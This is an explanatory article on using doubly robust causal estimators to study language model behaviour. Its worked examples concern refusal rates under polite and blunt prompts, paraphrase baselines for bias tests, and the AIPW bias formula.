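# Doubly robust causal estimation of language model behavior: what it can and cannot certify

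## Causal questions about a language model

Doubly robust estimation is a family of statistical methods for estimating causal effects. Each method fits two models to the data, one of how units came to receive a treatment and one of how the outcome depends on that treatment. If either model is correct, the estimate converges to the true value as data accumulate. James Robins and Andrea Rotnitzky derived the best-known version in 1995 for regression with missing data, and researchers have usually used it to study patients and people in social programmes.

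Researchers now apply these methods to language models, the programs behind chatbots, which take in text (the prompt) and produce more text (the response). Frauen, Brockschmidt and colleagues (2026) argue in *Causal Methods for LLM Development and Evaluation* that many decisions in building these systems are already causal questions about what would have happened if the prompt template, the training mixture or the model answering the query had been different.

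### Polite prompts and refusals

One causal claim is that polite phrasing lowers a model's refusal rate, the share of prompts it declines to answer. This is plausible because wording can change refusal rates considerably. *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025) found that several models refused more often when the prompt did not force an answer, with Llama 2 13B refusing 74% of the time on a task about offensive text.

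Comparing refusal rates for polite and blunt prompts in stored conversations can give a misleading estimate of the effect of politeness, because people do not choose their tone at random. Suppose a log holds 9,000 ordinary prompts and 1,000 on sensitive topics, and the model refuses 1% of the ordinary prompts and 20% of the sensitive ones, whatever the tone. Suppose also that people are more careful with sensitive questions, so that 40% of the sensitive prompts are polite, compared with 20% of the ordinary ones. The model then refuses 4.5% of the polite prompts and 2.5% of the blunt ones, so politeness appears to nearly double refusals even though it has no effect. If people were blunter about sensitive topics instead, politeness would appear to reduce refusals.

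Those numbers are invented, but wording does vary with the task in real traffic. Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration at Scale*, analysed 249,834 conversations on Claude.ai and found that users wrote more specific requests as the stakes rose, with high-stakes requests about 1.2 times as specific as throwaway ones. Tone also changes within a conversation. In *Exploring Human-LLM Conversations* (2024), the use of "please" rose steeply after the opening prompt and then fell. Worse, causation can also run in reverse, from a refusal to the tone of the next prompt. Shao and colleagues describe users who respond to a refusal with urgency or emotional appeals.

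### Potential outcomes and what identifies them

The standard notation makes the claim exact. Let $A=1$ if a prompt is polite and $A=0$ if it is blunt, and let $Y=1$ if the model refuses. Each request has two potential outcomes: $Y(1)$, what the model would do with the polite version, and $Y(0)$, what it would do with the blunt one. The average treatment effect is

$$\tau = \mathbb{E}[Y(1) - Y(0)],$$

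and the claim about politeness is that $\tau$ is below zero. A stored prompt reveals only one of its two potential outcomes. Im and Cho (2023), in *Active & Passive Causal Inference*, give this obstacle its usual name, the fundamental problem of causal inference.

Three assumptions let an analyst get from the stored data to $\tau$ anyway. Consistency ties the record to the potential outcomes. In the form that *Double Machine Learning Methods for Estimating Average Treatment Effects* (2022) uses,

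$$Y = A\,Y(1) + (1-A)\,Y(0),$$

so the outcome on record is the potential outcome of the treatment the unit actually got. This presumes that "polite" names one definite treatment, and *Compared to What?* (2026) points out that an attribute with several possible wordings does not.

The other two assumptions concern how the treatment came about. *Cross-Fitted Doubly Robust Estimation with Student-t Outcome Engines* (2026) states them compactly. Ignorability is

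$$\{Y(0), Y(1)\} \perp A \mid X,$$

where $X$ stands for the recorded covariates, such as topic. In words: among prompts with the same covariates, tone is unrelated to how the model would have responded to either version. Overlap is the condition that, for some $\epsilon>0$,

$$\epsilon < e(X) < 1-\epsilon, \qquad e(x) = P(A=1 \mid X=x).$$

The function $e$ is the propensity, the probability of treatment given the covariates. If nobody asks about a certain topic politely, the data can't show the effect of politeness for that topic. *Doubly robust estimators for the average treatment effect under positivity violations* (2018) notes that the effect cannot be identified if the true propensity is zero in some group.

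Given all three, the average potential outcome becomes something an analyst can compute from the log, a result that *Semiparametric doubly robust targeted double machine learning* (2022) uses as a running example:

$$\mathbb{E}[Y(a)] = \mathbb{E}\big[\,\mathbb{E}(Y \mid A=a, X)\,\big].$$

For each tone, we compute the refusal rate within each topic, then average these rates, weighting each topic by its overall share of the log. In the invented log, this gives $0.9 \times 1\% + 0.1 \times 20\% = 2.9\%$ for both tones, so the estimated effect is zero, which is correct.

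Ignorability is the weak point. No dataset can confirm it, because a missing confounder (a cause of both treatment and outcome) is not in the data. Recording more covariates makes ignorability more plausible, but Im and Cho warn that each addition also makes overlap harder to satisfy. Text is the extreme case, since conditioning on the entire prompt controls for every confounder in it but also fixes its tone, leaving no prompts with a different tone to compare.

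### Tokens, temperature and policies

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt $x$ and whatever it has produced so far, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Software draws one, appends it, and repeats until the response ends. The probability of a whole response $r$ is the product of its token probabilities:

$$\pi(r \mid x) = \prod_t p(r_t \mid x, r_1, \dots, r_{t-1}).$$

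Sampling temperature, $T$, controls how random the choice of each token is. If $z_v$ is the model's raw score for token $v$, the software draws $v$ with probability proportional to $\exp(z_v/T)$. A low $T$ concentrates the probability on the highest-scoring tokens, a high $T$ spreads it more evenly, and $T=0$ means always taking the top token. With sampling, the same prompt can produce different responses. *LLMbench* (2026), which describes a tool for comparing model outputs, shows one prompt run repeatedly on Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, where the first three responses were 442, 409 and 368 words long.

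Temperature can shift the average outcome as well as the spread. In *Inflation Attitudes of Large Language Models*, Anesti, Hill and Joseph (2025) had GPT-3.5-turbo play the respondents to a Bank of England household survey. Raising the temperature from 0 to 1.5 lowered the mean perceived inflation rate from 10.8% to 9.1% and raised the standard deviation from 3.8 to 5.6. A claim about the behavior of "GPT-3.5" is therefore incomplete unless it states the temperature. The model and its settings together have a definite behavior. They form a policy, a rule $\pi$ that gives each prompt a distribution over responses.

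Because the policy is random, a prompt's potential outcome is also random. The difference between a prompt's refusal probabilities under the two phrasings is fixed, and $\tau$ is the average of that difference over a population of prompts.

### Three data situations

What an analyst knows about the propensities depends on where the data came from.

In the best case, the analyst randomises the prompts. A coin flip decides whether each request is worded politely or bluntly, so the propensity is one half. Ignorability and overlap follow from this design. If each prompt starts a fresh conversation, the design also rules out interference, where one unit's treatment affects another unit's outcome. *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing* (2026) treats these conditions as true by construction for data generated this way.

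Often the analyst has only logs of another model's responses. The treatment is then the response or the model that gave it, and the two have different probabilities. The probability that the logging policy would produce the stored response is knowable in principle. Athey, Imbens and Ji (2026) report in *Estimating Causal Effects from Data Generated by Stochastic Algorithms* that most hosted open-weight models, and some closed ones from OpenAI and Google, can return token log-probabilities with the response. The draw depends only on the text the model received, so ignorability holds for the choice of response if the log keeps all of that text, including hidden instructions and earlier turns, but may not hold if any of it is missing. The probabilities are also very small. A response of 200 tokens, each with probability 0.8, has a probability of about $4 \times 10^{-20}$.

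The other probability, the propensity, is the chance that a given model received the query. Frauen and colleagues use the example of a router, software that sends each query to one of several models. If the router sends the hard queries to the large model, the large model looks worse in the logs than it is. Unless someone saved the router's rule, the analyst has to estimate the propensity from the prompts and assume that they contain the information the router used.

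The politeness log is an example of the hardest case, in which nobody assigned the texts' attributes. Users chose how to write, so no propensities were recorded, and any estimate of them has to come from the same text that carries the attribute. Feldman, Venugopal and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments*, found significant bias in naive estimates because text mixes treatment and covariate. Ignorability is then an assumption the analyst has to argue for, and overlap is in doubt.

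### Running the same prompt twice

A patient who has taken a drug cannot go back and not take it, but a language model can start again from the same state any number of times. Wang (2025) draws this contrast with medicine in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*. Anesti and colleagues overstate the difference when they write that their analysis "does not need to rely on the potential outcomes framework". Their effect for one simulated respondent is the answer with the economic news in the prompt minus the answer without it. This is still a difference of potential outcomes, although the researchers can observe both.

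*Cost Transparency of Enterprise AI Adoption* (Alavi, Nozari and Luangrath, 2025) estimates how the politeness of a prompt affects the length of the response. The study took 15,961 real prompts from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations, of which 20.8% were polite. GPT-4-Turbo rewrote each prompt in the opposite tone and then answered both versions. Responses averaged 483 tokens for polite prompts and 496 for blunt ones, a difference of 12.4. The paper's main estimate is 14.4 because its regression holds prompt length fixed and the polite prompts were two tokens longer, so the two figures measure slightly different effects. The regression also treats the 31,922 responses as unrelated, which ignores the pairing that made the design attractive. GPT-4-Turbo also classified the original prompts by tone, so the whole experiment depends on what that model treats as polite.

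Repeating a prompt many times makes it possible to measure how phrasing affects accuracy on a single question. In *Prompting Science Report 1*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o 198 graduate-level science questions, 100 times per phrasing. Accuracy differed between "Please answer" and "I order you to answer" by 61 percentage points on one question and by 63 points in the opposite direction on another. Across all the questions, they found no reliable difference for that model, but an average effect near zero can result from large effects that cancel out.

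Pairing and repetition also make estimates more precise. On HumanEval, a test of 164 programming problems, Wang calculates that two models must differ by about 11 points for the difference to be significant if the analysis ignores that both answered the same problems. Pairing lowers this threshold to 8 points, and averaging over repeated answers as well lowers it to 2 to 4. The same logic applies to two phrasings of a prompt. Repetition reduces only the part of a score's variance that comes from resampling answers. The rest comes from which questions happened to be on the test, and only adding questions reduces it.

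### When a doubly robust estimator is needed

An analyst who can run the model, change only the factor being studied, and easily score every response has little use for a doubly robust estimator. The analyst can run both versions, average the paired differences, and put an interval around the average. A more elaborate method becomes worth considering only when one of those conditions fails.

Scoring every response is usually the condition that fails. Refusals are rare in ordinary traffic. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) reports them in about 2.5% of sampled responses in LMSYS, another public collection of conversations, and under 1% in WildChat. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 1% to 0.5% at the usual 5% significance level, a study with separate groups needs roughly 4,700 prompts in each. It is expensive to have people read that many responses, though generating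 them is not. Searching for stock phrases can't replace human readers, since *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) found that about a tenth of refusals are implicit. A second language model can judge every response, but Frauen and colleagues note that if the judge is biased toward long responses, adding more judged examples makes the estimate more precise without removing the bias. People can instead label a random subset, chosen with known probabilities, and their labels can be used to correct the judge's scores. The corrected estimate has the doubly robust form described in the University of Oxford's *Doubly Robust Estimation*, which adds a propensity-weighted correction, based on the residuals, to an outcome model's predictions.

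Sometimes researchers cannot rerun the original interactions and have only the logs. The old model may be gone, or the outcome may be something only the original users could supply, such as whether they came back the next day. Some attributes also cannot be changed without changing others. A rewrite that makes a prompt sound more expert is likely to alter its vocabulary and length too, so the paired difference measures the combined effect of all these changes.

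### What it means to certify an effect

Certifying a causal claim means giving an interval for a stated estimand, with a stated error rate, under stated assumptions. The estimand is the exact quantity the study tries to estimate. An error rate of 5% means that the interval would miss the true value in at most 5% of repeated studies if the assumptions hold. For example, a study of politeness might give a 95% interval for the average change in refusal probability when a particular rewriting procedure makes a prompt polite. The interval would apply to opening English prompts from WildChat and one model version at temperature 0, with human readers deciding what counts as a refusal, so the claim would be much narrower than "polite phrasing lowers the refusal rate".

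The error rate covers only sampling error. In the invented log, the true effect of politeness is zero, but the naive comparison of 10,000 prompts gives a 95% interval for it of about 1.1 to 2.9 percentage points. With a million prompts in the same proportions, the interval narrows to between 1.9 and 2.1.

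## What counts as intervening on a prompt

The claim "polite phrasing lowers the refusal rate" is about an attribute of text, but a language model receives a specific string. To test the claim, researchers have to choose which strings count as the polite and blunt versions of a request. That choice is part of defining the estimand, so collecting more prompts can't determine it.

Let $m(s)$ be the probability that a policy refuses when it receives the string $s$. This probability has a definite value even for strings nobody has ever sent. The effect of an attribute of the string is harder to define. Analysts may replace one string with another, give a writer instructions about the attribute, or try to isolate the attribute, and these approaches estimate different effects.

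### Replacing, rewriting and isolating

A string replacement swaps one exact text for another. Meincke and colleagues did this when they compared "Please answer" with "I order you to answer". The effect on one prompt is $m(s') - m(s)$, and an analyst can average it over any set of prompts that allow the same swap. The intervention is well defined, and resampling can measure its effect as precisely as the budget allows. But the result covers only those two strings, so it isn't evidence about "Would you mind answering" unless somebody shows that this wording has the same effect as "Please answer".

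In an instructed rewrite, the analyst hands each prompt $x$ to a writer, either a person or another model, with an instruction such as "make this polite". The writer could produce many polite versions, so the treatment is a distribution over strings, $G_1(s \mid x)$, with $G_0$ for the blunt instruction. The effect is

$$\tau_G = \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\sum_s G_1(s \mid x)\,m(s) - \sum_s G_0(s \mid x)\,m(s)\Big].$$

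The effect of having a writer follow an instruction is well defined as long as the study fixes the writer, the instruction and the writer's settings. This effect includes everything else the writer alters along the way. If the writer is a model, the probabilities in $G$ can sometimes serve as propensities. Small changes to the instruction matter. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2025) point out in *RATE* that asking for a "more helpful" text and asking for a more helpful text with additional relevant information are requests for different attributes. Feldman and colleagues steer the writer through features inside the model, which gives a different $G$ and so a different effect.

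Most people who make a claim about politeness mean an isolated change, in which the tone changes and all other text stays fixed. If a text is written as $s(w, z)$, where $w$ is the attribute and $z$ is everything else, the effect of this change on that text is $m(s(1,z)) - m(s(0,z))$. The definition requires that both texts exist and that the analyst say what $z$ contains. Polite wording usually adds words, so $z$ can include length only if the writer cuts something else. This is why the estimate by Alavi and colleagues changed once they held prompt length fixed.

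Some attributes, such as whether a film review starts with a vowel, can be changed almost in isolation. For others, a suitable text may not exist. Reber and colleagues had GPT-4o change the sentiment of a neutral question about folding clothes and then change it back. The resulting question was about clothes that were "annoyingly the same size". An isolated change is therefore well defined only when the features to be held fixed are listed, and only for texts that can have the attribute.

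### Versions of a treatment

Epidemiologists have argued about the same problem for years. *Causality and causal inference in epidemiology* gives the example of obesity. Exercise and liposuction both reduce weight but may affect mortality differently, so "the effect of obesity" does not refer to a single quantity. *Formulating causal questions and principled statistical answers* gives the example of starting to breastfeed, which includes mothers who stop early and mothers who continue for months, with or without supplements.

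Such variety does no harm under treatment variation irrelevance, the assumption that a unit's potential outcome is the same under every comparable version of the treatment. *Not Just Why, but When and for Whom* (2026) traces this assumption to Tyler VanderWeele. Suppose it fails, and a model that refuses a blunt request 3% of the time refuses 2% of the time when the request opens with "Could you please", 3% with "I would be so grateful if", and 6% with "I am begging you". A study that uses these openings in the proportions 80, 15 and 5 will correctly find an average refusal rate of 2.35%, so that politeness lowers refusals. A study that uses them in the proportions 20, 30 and 50 will, also correctly, find a rate of 4.3%, so that politeness raises them.

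These numbers are invented, but language models do violate the assumption, often badly. *From Prompts to Constructs* (Lin, 2027), a review of psychological research on language models, describes an experiment on moral dilemmas where relabelling the options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" reversed many of the models' preferences. It also reports that trivial format changes have moved accuracy by as much as 76 percentage points.

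Yang, Levy and colleagues conclude in *Compared to What?* that every edit to a prompt is a compound treatment, which bundles the attribute with the words that express it. They list three responses from the causal literature: narrowing the treatment until its versions no longer differ in effect, varying the wording and showing that the effect is stable, or finding conditions under which an average over versions is meaningful. String replacement is the extreme case of narrowing. Instructed rewrites give an average over versions, weighted by how likely the writer is to produce each one.

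*Causality and causal inference in epidemiology* warns that if only well-specified interventions count as causes, then states such as obesity and high blood pressure are excluded, although much of epidemiology's success has come from studying them. This is a serious objection to a strict requirement where nobody can set the state directly, but it carries less weight for prompts, because an analyst who edits prompts can publish every string.

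### Comparing an edit with a paraphrase

Yang and colleagues tested how much of an edit's apparent effect comes from editing the prompt at all. They took 919 clinical vignettes from MedQA, a set of multiple-choice medical questions, leaving out those where the patient's gender mattered to the answer. Swapping all the gendered words changed the answer of an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model on 14.9% of the vignettes. Paraphrasing one sentence without changing the gender changed the answer on 14.1%, and the difference was not significant ($p = 0.27$). Without the paraphrase for comparison, the 14.9% could be mistaken for a serious gender bias. For a 70-billion-parameter model, answers changed on 7.4% of vignettes after the swap and 6.0% after the paraphrase, a small but significant difference ($p = 0.038$).

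The comparison depends on matching the size of the edits, because paraphrases that change more tokens cause more flips. On one medical question, flips rose from 6% to 14% as the share of changed tokens rose from 5% to 60%. Yang and colleagues therefore measured the share of tokens that each targeted edit changed, then had GPT-5.2 write a paraphrase that changed nearly the same share, allowing up to 50 attempts.

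Their test works prompt by prompt. Let $p_i$ be the original, $p_i'$ the targeted edit and $p_i''$ the paraphrase, and let $d$ measure how far apart the model's answer probabilities are for two prompts. The test computes

$$\Delta_i = d(p_i, p_i') - d(p_i, p_i'')$$

and asks whether the average of $\Delta_i$ is above zero, using a one-sided paired $t$-test. One choice of $d$ is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which runs from 0 for identical probabilities to 1 for answers with no overlap. For flip rates, which give one number per dataset, the researchers resampled the prompts many times and recomputed the difference.

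They then returned to MedPerturb, a benchmark on which gender and writing style had reportedly influenced models' medical advice more than that of human experts. It has 100 vignettes, each with three yes-or-no questions about care. Combining four kinds of edit, three questions, five measures and two Llama 3.1 models gave 120 tests, of which only 5 were significant after correction for multiple testing. All 5 came from the smaller model and from "colorful" edits, which add exclamations and words like "really". Paraphrases were also poorly matched in size to large edits such as these. When the target was to change more than 20% of tokens, only 43 of 196 paraphrases came within tolerance, and the rest changed too little. Some of the "colorful" effect may therefore reflect edit size, although half of those paraphrases reached at least 97% of their target.

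The method can detect a real effect. When the researchers swapped gender and then asked whether the patient was male, the two models changed their answers 87% and 96% of the time. The method also found clear bias in Bias-in-Bios, a collection of professional biographies. Two Qwen3 models classified each of 4,472 people as a professor or a nurse. Changing a biography from male to female lowered the log-odds of "professor" by about 0.5, which multiplies the odds by roughly 0.6. This rarely changed the answer, because the models usually gave one answer a much higher probability than the other. For the larger model, the swap changed the answer only 0.7 percentage points more often than the paraphrase did.

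That last result is strong largely because of its design. The sample had equal numbers of male and female biographies, and the regression coded a swap to female as $+1$ and a swap to male as $-1$. Any shift that editing causes equally in both directions therefore cancels between the two groups.

The flip rate and the divergence have no such sign, which limits what a null result can show. If a gender swap changes the answers for 15 of 100 patients from "see a doctor" to "stay at home", and a paraphrase changes 8 answers one way and 7 the other, both flip rates are 15%, but the swap has an average effect of 15 points and the paraphrase an average effect of 1. On DiscrimEval, a benchmark of yes-or-no decisions about people, changing the profile from white to Black raised the larger Llama model's log-odds of "yes" by 1.00 on average over 70 scenarios, but none of the 14 demographic contrasts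 passed the paraphrase test. Because the test ignored the direction of changes, this result doesn't show whether the model consistently favours one group.

A signed average needs a baseline too, because paraphrases can push answers in one direction. When Yang and colleagues repeated an older study of pain treatment with GPT-2 Large, all 28 paraphrase comparisons showed a significant shift in the average probability of denying treatment at the 5% level, and 18 remained significant after correction. A paraphrase may also change a vignette's meaning, so the targeted edit must have a larger effect to stand out. Yang and colleagues therefore read a null result as "indistinguishable from paraphrasing", not as proof of no effect. Even a significant result is an average over the particular wordings they used and does not isolate the effect of gender itself.

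### Facts the prompt leaves out

An edit can also change parts of the implied situation that the prompt never mentions. Gui and Toubia (2025), in *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior*, had GPT-4o-mini play a shopper choosing whether to buy each of 40 grocery products, at 11 prices from zero to twice the regular price. They also asked it to fill in facts that the prompt had left open. Although only the stated price changed in the prompt, as it rose the model gave higher values for the price the shopper had paid last time, the price of a competing brand and the number of days until the product expired.

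The simulated demand curve was implausible. Purchases rose and then fell as the price increased, even with the zero price excluded, whereas purchases among about 1,000 human respondents fell as prices rose. Stating the missing facts in the prompt is the obvious repair, but it creates another problem. Once the prompt for Coca-Cola gave a competitor's price, the simulated shoppers bought Coca-Cola if and only if it cost no more than the competitor. Gui and Toubia call this focalism, meaning that a fact becomes important because the prompt mentions it. In another dataset, the average error in purchase probability was 0.225 when the prompt gave 14 demographic facts about each person. Adding a score for how readily the person spends money cut the error to 0.097, but with 30 facts it was back up to 0.193.

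They trace the problem to ambiguity. A prompting strategy is ambiguous if it turns two questions with different correct answers into the same prompt. No model can then answer both correctly. For example, "The product is priced at $5" could mean that an experimenter set the price to $5, or that the price happens to be $5 in a shop where other prices are probably high as well. In the usual notation, the two questions concern $P(Y \mid do(D))$ and $P(Y \mid D)$ respectively, where $D$ is the price, $Y$ is the purchase and $do$ marks an intervention.

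Their remedy is to reveal the design. The new prompt states that the price was drawn at random from a given range and that the customer sees only one price and does not know about the randomisation. This reduced GPT-4o-mini's average error from 0.532 to 0.397 and helped every model they tested, by between 1% and over 60%. After fine-tuning (further training) on the human survey, the error was 0.113 when both training and testing revealed the design, against 0.134 when neither did. The comparison between the original prompts is a compound treatment, though, because the old prompt told the model that it was a customer and the new one told it that it was an expert in predicting customers. Some of the gain may come from the change of role.

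Horton, Filippas and Manning (2026), in *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents*, reply that this is a question of external validity, meaning whether a result carries over to other settings. Their example is a simulated employer who must hire one of two dishwashers. Across 43 models, a minimum wage of $15 an hour raised the hired worker's pay by $1.31 when the prompt gave no typical wage for the job, and by $1.98 when it gave a typical wage of $12. Without a stated typical wage, a model may infer one from the wages the applicants request, which change with the minimum wage. But human employers would probably do the same. In both cases the experimenter has randomised the manipulation perfectly, so the experiment identifies its effect.

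Horton and colleagues are right if the estimand is the effect of the printed wage on the model's choice, because the inferred wage is then a consequence of the treatment and part of how it works. Gui and Toubia are right if the estimand is the effect of price on shoppers with competing prices held fixed, because the prompt does not hold them fixed. Most claims about a model's own behavior concern the first kind of effect. A study that reports such an effect still has to say what the prompt left unspecified, since adding one sentence about typical wages raised the estimate by half.

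### Rewriting twice

Reber and colleagues try to isolate the effect of a single change to a text, using rewrites that also change other things. They study reward models, which score responses and are used to train many chatbots. In one of their examples, GPT-4o rewrites a review full of typing errors so that it starts with a consonant instead of a vowel, but it also corrects the errors, unasked. The score rises from −7.6 to −5.6, so comparing the original with the rewrite suggests that starting with a vowel lowers the score by two points.

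Their method, RATE, rewrites the text a second time to restore the attribute and compares the two rewrites. The restored review starts with a vowel again but has no typing errors. It scores −5.6, the same as the first rewrite, so the estimated effect is zero.

The algebra shows what this requires. Let $w$ be the attribute, $z$ the features that rewriting never touches and $\xi$ the features it may alter by accident, such as spelling. Suppose the score has the form $f(w,z) + h(\xi)$. For a text that starts with the attribute, the second rewrite's score minus the first's is

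$$f(1,z) - f(0,z) + h(\xi'') - h(\xi'),$$

where $\xi'$ and $\xi''$ are the accidental features after the first and second rewrites. If both come from the same distribution, the last two terms cancel on average and leave the effect of the attribute. In a test on film reviews, the researchers put typing errors only into reviews that began with a vowel. As the errors became more frequent, the estimates from raw comparisons and single rewrites drifted away from zero, while RATE's stayed close to it.

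The unintended edits do not cancel if they depend on the direction of the rewrite. If a writer adds an apology whenever it makes a prompt polite, and removes it whenever it makes the prompt blunt, RATE's estimate of the effect of politeness includes the effect of the apology. Cancellation also fails if the accidental features interact with the attribute, for example if a reward model penalizes spelling mistakes more heavily in formal text. Such interactions are likely with refusal probabilities, because they cannot fall below zero. A tidier layout can lower a blunt prompt's 1% refusal rate by at most one point, but it might lower a 20% rate by five. Reber and colleagues offer their two conditions only as sufficient, to show that the method can work. They judge the quality of the rewrites by reading them.

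### A template for the estimand

A behavioral claim becomes an estimand once the analyst has filled in five entries. The table does this for two claims.

| Entry | "Polite phrasing lowers refusals" | "The model treats women differently" |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | One opening prompt | One clinical vignette where gender is irrelevant to care |
| Versions compared | Polite and blunt rewrites of the same prompt by a named writer model, with both instructions and the writer's settings published | Female and male versions, made with a published list of word swaps |
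| Distribution of surrounding text | English prompts sampled from WildChat, with no earlier turns and no hidden instructions | Vignettes sampled from a named benchmark, with one fixed question after each |
| Model and settings | One dated model version at temperature 0 | One dated model version at temperature 0.7 |
| Outcome | Whether human readers say the response declines the request | Probability that the response advises a clinic visit, female minus male |

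The surrounding text needs an entry because the same edit can have different effects in different contexts. Making naturally polite prompts blunt may not have the opposite effect of making naturally blunt prompts polite, and Reber and colleagues found that effects in the two groups can differ substantially. The outcome needs as much care as the treatment. Lin cites models that agreed with both "I am an extrovert" and "I am an introvert", so a shift in one of those answers would be poor evidence of a change in personality.

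No estimator can fix a contrast that is not well defined. A doubly robust estimator assumes that $Y(1)$ and $Y(0)$ are well defined and adjusts for how units came to be treated or untreated. If "polite" covers wordings with different effects, the estimator will converge to an average over the polite wordings in the log. It can converge to a different number on a log from users with other habits, even if the propensity and outcome models are both correct.

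## How doubly robust estimators work

After stating the estimand, an analyst must estimate it from data. Suppose a log contains 1,000 prompts, 400 on sensitive topics and 600 on benign ones. Suppose also that "polite" means one specific wording, and that the log records each prompt's topic, which is the only confounder.

| Topic | Tone | Prompts | Refusals | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive | Polite | 100 | 50 | 0.50 |
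| Sensitive | Blunt | 300 | 180 | 0.60 |
| Benign | Polite | 450 | 45 | 0.10 |
| Benign | Blunt | 150 | 30 | 0.20 |

Politeness lowers the refusal rate by 0.10 within each topic, so the true effect is $\tau = -0.10$. The model refused 95 of the 550 polite prompts (0.173) and 210 of the 450 blunt ones (0.467), a raw difference of −0.294, which is almost three times the true effect. The raw difference is larger because the polite prompts are mostly benign ones: users were polite in three quarters of the benign prompts but in only a quarter of the sensitive ones.

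### Two ways to adjust for topic

Outcome regression fills in the missing potential outcomes with predictions. Let $\mu_a(x) = \mathbb{E}[Y \mid A=a, X=x]$ be the refusal rate for tone $a$ and topic $x$, and let a hat mark a fitted version. The estimate is

$$\hat\tau_{\text{OR}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \big[\hat\mu_1(X_i) - \hat\mu_0(X_i)\big].$$

With the rates in the table, the average prediction would be $0.4 \times 0.50 + 0.6 \times 0.10 = 0.26$ if every prompt were polite and 0.36 if every prompt were blunt.

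Inverse probability weighting uses the propensity, rather than predictions of refusal, to make the polite prompts resemble the whole log. Sensitive prompts had a 0.25 chance of being polite, so each polite one gets a weight of $1/0.25 = 4$, and the 100 polite ones represent all 400. Each polite benign prompt gets a weight of $1/0.75$, or 4/3. The weighted refusals add up to $50 \times 4 + 45 \times 4/3 = 260$, a refusal rate of 0.26 over the log's 1,000 prompts. The same calculation for blunt prompts, with weights $1/(1-\hat e)$, gives 0.36.

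Both methods give the right answer here because both models are correct. Outcome regression is generally biased if the outcome model is wrong, as is weighting if the propensity model is wrong. *Doubly Robust Estimation in Missing Data and Causal Inference Models* (Bang and Robins, 2005) describes considerable debate among statisticians about which method to prefer, since nobody working with observational data can be sure that either model is correct.

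### Predictions plus weighted residuals

Augmented inverse probability weighting, or AIPW, starts from the outcome model's predictions and uses weighting to correct them. The correction comes from the residuals, the differences between the observed outcomes and their predictions:

$$\hat\tau_{\text{AIPW}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \left[\hat\mu_1(X_i) - \hat\mu_0(X_i) + \frac{A_i\,(Y_i - \hat\mu_1(X_i))}{\hat e(X_i)} - \frac{(1-A_i)(Y_i - \hat\mu_0(X_i))}{1-\hat e(X_i)}\right].$$

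Suppose the propensities are correct but the outcome model ignores topic, predicting a refusal probability of 0.173 for every polite prompt and 0.467 for every blunt one. Among the 100 polite sensitive prompts, the model predicts 17.3 refusals and the log has 50, a surplus of 32.7. Among the 450 polite benign prompts, it predicts 77.7 and the log has 45, a shortfall of 32.7. These errors would cancel if unweighted, but with weights of 4 and 4/3 they add up to 87.3, or 0.087 per prompt in the log. Adding this correction raises the estimate for polite prompts from 0.173 to 0.26. The correction for blunt prompts is −0.107, which lowers their estimate from 0.467 to 0.36. The estimated effect is $0.26 - 0.36 = -0.10$.

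In the reverse case, the outcome model uses the correct rates for each topic, but the propensity model ignores topic and gives every prompt the overall share of polite prompts, 0.55. The residuals add up to zero in each row of the table, so the correction is zero whatever the weights, and the estimate is again −0.10.

If both models ignore topic, the weights are equal and the residuals cancel across topics, so AIPW returns the raw difference, −0.294. Kang and Schafer (2007) write that, at least in some settings, "two wrong models are not better than one".

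Robins, Rotnitzky and Zhao proposed augmented weighting in 1994, though the University of Oxford's notes trace the estimator to a 1995 paper by Robins and Rotnitzky. Scharfstein, Rotnitzky and Robins showed in 1999 that augmented weighting was doubly robust. Bang and Robins later extended the method to treatments that change over time and put it in a form that ordinary regression software could run.

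### Why one correct model is enough

The proof takes only a few lines. Let $\bar\mu_1$ and $\bar e$ be the functions that the fitted models approach as the log grows, whether or not they are the true ones. Among prompts with covariates $X$, a share $e(X)$ is polite, and their average residual is $\mu_1(X) - \bar\mu_1(X)$. So

$$\mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{A\,(Y-\bar\mu_1(X))}{\bar e(X)} \,\Big|\, X\right] = \frac{e(X)}{\bar e(X)}\big(\mu_1(X) - \bar\mu_1(X)\big).$$

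Adding the prediction $\bar\mu_1(X)$, subtracting the true rate $\mu_1(X)$ and averaging over $X$ gives the bias for polite prompts:

$$\text{bias}_1 = \mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{\big(\bar e(X) - e(X)\big)\big(\bar\mu_1(X) - \mu_1(X)\big)}{\bar e(X)}\right].$$

The bias is zero if either model is correct, because a correct propensity model makes the first factor zero everywhere and a correct outcome model does the same for the second. The same argument works for blunt prompts. The algebra does not involve causation. The analyst needs consistency, ignorability and overlap only afterwards, to interpret $\mathbb{E}[\mu_1(X)]$ as the refusal rate that would result if every prompt were polite.

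The formula also applies when the models are slightly wrong, as they usually are. In the next table, both models ignore topic at first, then every fitted value moves halfway to the truth, and then halfway again. The table shows how far each estimate is from −0.10.

| Errors in the fitted models | Outcome regression | Inverse weighting | AIPW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 0.194 | 0.194 | 0.194 |
| Half | 0.097 | 0.091 | 0.057 |
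| Quarter | 0.048 | 0.049 | 0.016 |

Halving the errors in both nuisance functions roughly halves the bias of outcome regression and of weighting, but it cuts the bias of AIPW by about 70%, and the reduction approaches 75% as the errors get smaller. At the true nuisance functions, a small error in either one has no first-order effect on the AIPW estimate, a property econometricians call Neyman orthogonality.

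Bang and Robins checked the theory with simulated missing data, which pose the same mathematical problem as causal estimation. They drew 1,000 samples of 500 observations and estimated a mean whose true value was 1. Weighting with a wrong missingness model was off by −0.31 on average, and outcome regression with a wrong outcome model was off by −0.36. The doubly robust estimator was off by −0.02 when only the outcome model was wrong and by 0.00 when only the missingness model was wrong. When both models were right, its variance matched that of outcome regression, so the extra protection caused almost no loss of precision in that setting.

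They also suggest comparing the doubly robust estimate with the two simpler ones, because a large gap is evidence that a model is wrong. They acknowledge that agreement is weaker evidence that the models are right. In the politeness log, for example, all three methods give exactly −0.294 if both models ignore topic.

### The influence function and the standard error

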